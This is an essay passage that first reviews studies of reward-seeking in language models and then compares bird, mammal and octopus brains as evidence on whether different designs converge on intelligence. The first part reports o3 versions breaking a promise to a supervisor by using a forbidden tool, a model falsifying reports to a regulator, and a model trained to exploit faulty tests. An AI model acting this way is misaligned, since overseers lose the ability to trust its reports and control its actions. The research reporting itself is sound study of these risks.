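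The team tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On a set of short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. They then applied it to versions of o3 from different stages of one run of reward training, before any safety training. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, rose from early to late versions. The gap changed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership or the law, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

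In a more worrying test, a model promised a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then found it could not finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, as a percentage of about 300 runs.

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reward training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reward training | 87% | 9% |

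The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Without the documents, the early version broke its promise much more often than in either column. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents, which discuss honesty at length, made both copies more honest. That makes the percentages themselves harder to compare, but it affects the gap less. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same team, reports a similar pattern when the model had to falsify reports to a regulator to avoid negative consequences.

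Training a model specifically to cheat had an even clearer effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit faulty tests. The trained model's average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second model, based on Kimi K2.5, had learned to cheat less thoroughly and changed far less.

The o3 results come from a single training run, and the first reported attempt to repeat them in another model failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) compared versions of the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 from before and after reward training and found no such effect. Both results may be right, since Olmo 3 is much less capable than o3 and probably had far less reward training. But the Olmo result means that reward training does not make every language model reward-seeking.

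None of these experiments compares architectures. The o3 and Olmo tests vary how much reward training a model had on top of imitation, which changes the learning paradigm within one design. The Redwood comparison varies what the reward training taught.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The usual remedy for a goal like "go right" is more varied training. If some levels have the coin on the left, an agent that always goes right will earn less reward. This may not work for reward-seeking, because a model that correctly works out what the grader rewards will score well in every environment.

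Variety could even make the problem worse. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 training attempts, split evenly across tasks. A trick that works on only one task gets 1,000 attempts' worth of practice if there are 10 tasks, but only ten if there are 1,000. A habit that helps on every task, such as considering what the grader will check, can gain from all 10,000 attempts in both cases.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research put this kind of reasoning into a general mathematical framework. It divides the pressure that makes a trait more or less common during reward training into separate, measurable parts. They tested it on several training procedures and models. The framework predicts that, for the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including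 reward-seeking.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model. In the model, each answer comes either from reasoning about reward or from a skill specific to the task. Both improve with practice, and improvement on one task partly carries over to similar tasks. If reasoning about reward works somewhat better on average at the start, and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do, it becomes dominant once there are enough different tasks. The number of tasks needed is higher when reasoning about reward is rarer at the start, and the relation is roughly a power law.

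The essay warns against taking its details seriously. For example, it assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does nothing for a model that also reasons about reward. Readers objected more broadly that arithmetic also helps across many tasks and is not reward-seeking. Trying to do what the user asked also works almost everywhere, as long as the grader is accurate. The argument explains why training favours general strategies, but showing that it will favour reward-seeking over the others takes further assumptions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

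Which motive a model ends up with may depend on how common each motive is at the start. The advantage formula for reward training takes the difference between an answer's reward and the average reward, then divides it by the standard deviation. If each training step multiplies an answer's probability by about 1 + c·A, where A is the answer's advantage and c is a small constant, two traits that earn the same reward stay in the same ratio however long training lasts. If answers with one trait keep a constant lead in advantage over the rest, the ratio between the two groups grows by a constant factor at each step. A trait that begins in one answer in a million needs about 20 doublings of that ratio to appear in half of them.

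The same rule predicts how fast the average reward, R, should rise. Averaged over all answers, the distance from the mean times the advantage is σ²/σ, so

dR/dt = c·σ

where σ is the standard deviation of rewards among answers to the same problem. If half of the answers are right, σ is 0.5. If 99% are right, it is about 0.1, and progress is only a fifth as fast. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested this equation on 318 training runs with different reward functions. With the constant fitted on just one run, the predicted gains correlated with the actual ones at 0.79. The report also found that a model's behaviour before reward training helps to predict its behaviour afterwards, but that some behaviours became much more or less common in between. Predictions improved when they also took into account how strongly the reward favoured each behaviour.

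These results make Marblestone's claim more precise. A model that starts from human text already has many human motives, and reward training changes their proportions. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this a rich-get-richer process, since the strategies a model tries first get the most practice. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that reward can act only on motives the model tries out during training. An agent that starts from nothing has no such motives, so its reward function and environment have to supply all its motives. But if a motive such as reward-seeking earns slightly more reward than honest work, enough training could make it dominant even in a model that began with good values.

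### Alignment training that carries over

Developers also train models directly to behave well, and it matters whether the good behaviour extends to situations unlike those in training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared several training methods on older Claude models. One method trained the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This reduced its rate of misbehaviour to about zero in tests where the model itself faced a fictional dilemma and could misbehave, although the training had been about other people's choices.

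Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training directly on cases that resembled the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits.

The simulator view offers a natural explanation. An adviser who gives thoughtful answers about other people's dilemmas is probably a decent character in other respects, while an assistant that secretly plants security flaws is probably not. A model trained on examples that closely match a test may learn only what to do in that kind of test. If this explanation is right, the method depends on pretraining with human text. Nobody could train a system like AlphaZero this way, because it has no language and its training data contains no human characters.

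A less comforting possibility is that a model behaves well after such training because it seeks reward and has learned that graders reward ethical behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from Bronson Schoen and colleagues that alignment training carried over less well when a model was more aware of its graders. Researchers could test this explanation by giving two copies of an ethically trained model opposite beliefs about whether their grader rewards honesty. If both copies stayed honest, the training would have changed more than the model's beliefs about the grader.

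Kutasov and colleagues varied the training data within one family of models, as Betley and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Every language model in these experiments had already learned from a vast amount of human text, so the experiments cannot show what a system without that text would pursue. The boat-racing agent learned without human text, but it differs from a language model in so many other ways that comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of any one difference.

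A fairer test of architecture is possible because the Allen Institute has built both Olmo 3 and a partly recurrent counterpart, Olmo Hybrid. If both models received the same reward training, researchers could measure whether one sided with its grader more than the other did. Testing the effect of human text would be harder because it would require two agents with the same architecture, reward and environment, only one of which had first learned from text. The environment would also have to be simple enough for the agent without text training to learn something.

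## What animal brains show about separate routes to intelligence

Nobody has built two generally intelligent machines with different designs, but evolution has produced clever animals with very different brains. Crows and apes solve some of the same problems, although their last common ancestor, a lizard-like animal, lived about 320 million years ago. If their abilities evolved separately, they provide a natural experiment on how brain architecture affects intelligence. The comparison is less informative if both inherited the essential circuits from that ancestor, because their brains would then be closer to two versions of one design.

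### Telling convergence from common descent

Biologists call a trait homologous if two species inherited it from a common ancestor, and convergent if they evolved it separately. Vertebrates, such as people, and cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, both have eyes with a lens and a retina, but most of the nearest relatives of each group do not. The two eyes are also built differently. In a human eye, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap, which causes a blind spot. In an octopus's eye, the fibres run behind the cells, so there is no blind spot. Biologists conclude from such evidence that this kind of eye evolved at least twice.

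Whether two traits are homologous or convergent can depend on what biologists compare. A bird's wing and a bat's wing are homologous as forelimbs but convergent as wings, because their common ancestor had forelimbs but could not fly. The same problem arises with brains. Every vertebrate has a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, so the dispute is about the circuits inside it.

In mammals, most of the pallium is the neocortex, a sheet with six layers of neurons. In birds, the neurons of the pallium form clusters instead, many of them in a region called the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR). Anatomists once took this as a sign that birds act mostly by reflex, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025). In the 1960s, Harvey Karten traced the connections in bird brains and found circuits much like those of the neocortex. He thought birds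 and mammals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos, found that the neocortex and the DVR grow from different parts of the pallium, and concluded that they evolved separately.

In this circuit, input neurons receive signals from the senses through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and pass them to integrator neurons. The integrator neurons pass them to output neurons, which send signals out of the pallium.

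### The 2025 papers on birds and mammals

Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 addressed the question, and two of them combined Karten's approach with Puelles's. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues studied when and where each station's neurons form. They injected chick and gecko embryos at three stages with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA. This marked the neurons born around the time of injection, and the researchers later looked at where those neurons had settled. They compared the results with the known sequence in mice.

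| Circuit | Part of the embryonic pallium | First neurons in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neocortex | Dorsal | Output |
| Chick DVR | Ventral | Input |
| Chick hyperpallium | Dorsal | No fixed order |
| Gecko dorsal cortex | Dorsal | Output |
| Gecko DVR | Ventral | Input |

The hyperpallium, a second region with a three-station circuit, is the part of the bird brain that grows from the same embryonic area as the neocortex. Even there, a neuron's time of birth did not predict its role, although it does in mice. The same team had used the technique to show that the circuit of the cerebellum forms in the same order across species, so it can detect inheritance where it exists.

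They also compared which genes were active in 3,123 chick neurons and 3,634 mouse neurons that formed early. They sorted equal numbers of neurons from each species into groups by gene activity. Four of the six groups of excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, each came almost entirely from one species, but none of the four groups of inhibitory neurons, which damp signals down, did.

*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the second paper, compared 91,829 cells from the whole adult chicken pallium with data from mice and lizards. Nearly all the inhibitory neuron types had a clear counterpart in mice. So did excitatory neurons around the hippocampus, which is important for memory, but most other excitatory neurons had diverged. Two regions of the bird brain that grow from different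 parts of the embryo also became partly alike in gene activity late in development, so different starting points can lead to similar neurons even within one brain.

The third team studied enhancers, stretches of DNA that help switch on genes in particular cell types. Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, trained neural networks to predict which cell type uses a given stretch of DNA. Networks trained on mouse or human DNA could identify most types of supporting cell from chicken DNA. Excitatory neurons matched less well, although those in one bird region, the mesopallium, resembled neurons in the deep layers of the neocortex.

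These results suggest that the circuits reached a similar layout by different paths, using some inherited parts. They have not ended the dispute, partly because the two sides define homology differently. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues count circuits as homologous only if they develop in the same way, while other researchers accept cells with matching gene activity wherever they formed. Maria Tosches of Columbia University told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, while Onur Güntürkün of Ruhr University Bochum thought the findings fitted Karten better. The gecko results are also consistent with inheritance, since the gecko's dorsal cortex and the mouse's neocortex both start with output neurons. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, from September 2026, still describes the matching of pallial regions across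 vertebrates as a long-standing debate.

Bird and mammal brains evolved in different ways from the brain of a common ancestor. Their architectures therefore differ less than the contrast between clusters of neurons in birds and layers in mammals suggests, which matters when comparing them with machines.

### What the finished circuits have in common

The adult circuits are similar but not identical. According to *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, integrator neurons in birds send more feedback to the other two stations, and input neurons in the DVR connect directly to the striatum, a region that helps select movements. The paper treats these differences as support for multiple realizability. *Conscious birds* explains that researchers have also found layers and columns in the bird pallium, but only in its sensory areas.

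Other similarities seem to have evolved separately. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four that may be necessary for complex cognition: many neurons in areas that combine information, a region that works like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, a dense supply of dopamine to these areas, and similar activity during working memory. If every clever vertebrate needs these features, the number of workable designs may be small. But finding a feature in two lineages doesn't show that it is necessary, because both may have it for some other reason.

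An experiment published in October 2026 comes closest to comparing algorithms. Philipp Schmidbauer and Andreas Nieder trained two crows to watch moving dots on a screen and peck left or right to report which way the dots were moving. Monkeys and people have often done the same task. In monkeys, some neurons become steadily more active as evidence for one direction builds up, and the animal responds when their activity reaches a threshold. Cockerill (2026), in *Two Crows Took a Classic Psychology Test*, reports that the researchers recorded 248 neurons in the crows and found "primate-like computational dynamics". The crows took about 235 milliseconds to respond, roughly half as long as primates, without losing accuracy.

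This suggests that differently wired brains can use a similar procedure, at least for one simple decision. However, the study included only two birds, each trained for more than 100 sessions, and a choice between two directions may leave little room for different algorithms.

### Planning, tools and causes

The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed the best-known test of planning, the spoon test. It is based on a story about a girl who dreams that she can't eat the pudding at a party because she has no spoon, and who takes a spoon to bed the next night. In the animal version, the subject has to pick up a tool for a later task. Apes passed in a 2006 study by Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call, and ravens passed in a 2017 study by Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath.

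But an animal can pass without imagining the future. If using a tool has often led to food, the tool itself becomes attractive, and the animal may pick it up for that reason alone. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) simulated both studies with this kind of learning rule, and the simulated animals also behaved as if they were planning. Lind finds it odd that researchers dismiss associative learning as too weak to explain such behaviour when AI programs that use it beat people at chess. Apes and ravens might therefore both pass by planning, both by association, or each in a different way, and the test scores would look the same.

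Later experiments made the simple explanation harder to defend. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, crows saw an apparatus, chose among five objects five minutes later, and reached the apparatus ten minutes after that. They chose the right tool for each of two apparatuses and ignored tools that had been useful before, so a general liking for tools cannot explain their choices. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* (Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues, 2019), crows used one tool to get another and the second to get food, with each stage out of sight of the others. *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* calls this conclusive evidence that birds can mentally represent a tool problem.

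Other results have been less consistent. Scrub jays stored food in places where they had learned to expect no breakfast, but Canada jays did not, as *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* notes. The species may differ, or the scrub jay result may be unreliable. In one study, apes could not keep a token and exchange it for food much later, which some researchers took as a sign of poor foresight. *Great apes can defer exchange* repeated the test, and chimpanzees and orangutans succeeded, though the study could not determine what strategy they used.

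Tests of causal understanding have had similarly mixed results. Sarah Jelbert and colleagues (2014) gave New Caledonian crows tubes of water with food floating out of reach. The crows dropped in objects to raise the water, preferred objects that sink to ones that float, and chose tubes filled with water over tubes filled with sand. But they failed when a hidden pipe joined two tubes, so that stones dropped into one raised the food in the other. They may have understood something about sinking objects but not about hidden connections, or they may have relied on seeing the food come closer.

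For a broader comparison, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted a set of 16 tasks designed for primates to test eight hand-raised ravens. By four months of age, the ravens did about as well as adult chimpanzees and orangutans in most areas, though not in spatial tasks. Eight birds raised by people are a small and unusual sample. It is also unclear how general these abilities are. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* says it is uncertain whether New Caledonian crows, the most skilful toolmakers among birds, have enhanced abilities beyond their tool skills.

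The choice of tests also favours finding similarities between birds and primates. Researchers mostly give birds tasks that primates are known to do, so they learn more about shared strengths than about different ones. Chickadees remember where they have hidden tens of thousands of seeds, and apes would do poorly on a test of that skill. Crows and apes may also score equally on some tests because the tests are too easy to show a difference. Nieder estimates that a corvid brain has about twice as many neurons as a primate brain of the same mass. At that ratio, a 10-gram bird brain would still have only about a twentieth as many neurons as a 400-gram chimpanzee brain, and the larger brain may have advantages that none of these tasks measures.

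### The octopus

Octopus intelligence evolved much more independently. The octopus's last common ancestor with vertebrates was probably a small worm-like animal that lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a simple brain. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly two-thirds of them in its arms. In 2001 Germán Sumbre and colleagues showed that an arm cut off from the brain could still make a normal reaching movement when they stimulated its nerve cord. The brain can apparently start the movement while the arm controls many of the details.

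But an octopus's brain can also use vision to direct an arm. Tamar Gutnick and colleagues (2011) built a maze in which an octopus had to reach through a tube with one arm and choose the compartment where it could see food. Most of the animals learned to do this.

Octopuses have escaped from tanks, unscrewed jar lids and carried shells as shields, but these feats reveal little about how general their intelligence is. An octopus that pulls and twists everything it touches may open a jar without understanding lids. Nobody has compared octopuses with apes on a broad set of tasks like the one the ravens took. In one of the better controlled studies of an octopus relative, Alexandra Schnell and colleagues (2021) found that cuttlefish would wait up to 130 seconds for food they preferred, while crows and ravens have waited several minutes in similar tests. However, the team tested only six cuttlefish,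 and only on waiting.

Octopuses show that flexible behaviour can arise in an animal whose body and nervous system are very different from a vertebrate's. They do not yet show that such a body and nervous system can support the general ability of a crow, let alone a person. Bradley Colquitt of the University of California, Santa Cruz, told Quanta Magazine that learning how octopuses became intelligent might reveal which constraints apply to all animals.

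### From animals to machines

Brains without a neocortex can support tool use and probably some planning, although scientists once considered that architecture essential. This makes it less plausible that general intelligence requires one particular layout, which modestly supports the claim that different designs can reach it. Crows and apes also have overlapping abilities despite their different wiring, which is modest evidence against the claim that different designs produce distinct kinds of intelligence.

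Scientists study crows and apes because they are clever, so these cases do not show how often a new architecture would succeed, or how much time and how many failed lineages it would take. These animals also fall short of general intelligence by most definitions. No crow or chimpanzee approaches the median human across most cognitive tasks, so by that standard evolution has produced general intelligence once.

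Language and cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on what the last one learned, may explain why human intelligence is more general than that of other animals. New Caledonian crows make tools whose shapes vary between populations, but they have nothing like a science that grows over centuries. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* reports that children aged two and a half beat chimpanzees and orangutans on most of the social tasks in the primate test set, but not on the physical ones. If human generality depends heavily on learning from other people, comparing how crow and ape brains are wired misses much of its cause. A language model, unlike a crow or an ape, is trained on the written products of human culture.

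Crows, apes and octopuses also share much that machines may lack. Each has neurons, a body to feed and protect, and a lifetime of learning from its own actions in the same physical world. Natural selection shaped them all for survival and reproduction, so they all faced the pressures that Karpathy contrasts with those on language models. They differ mainly in architecture and in the details of their bodies, while the objective hardly varies. Comparing them is like the experiments in which transformers and recurrent networks learn from the same text. The comparison gives little indication of what would happen if the objective or the learning signal changed as well.

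Animal studies are therefore most informative about profiles of ability. They offer a little evidence about internal algorithms, mainly from recordings such as those in the two crows, and almost none about whether a different architecture leads to different goals. Animal breeding does hint at the effect of changing the objective. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding only the tamest foxes in each generation, and within a few generations some cubs whined for human attention and licked people's hands. The foxes' brains kept the same basic plan, but selection for tameness had changed their disposition toward people.
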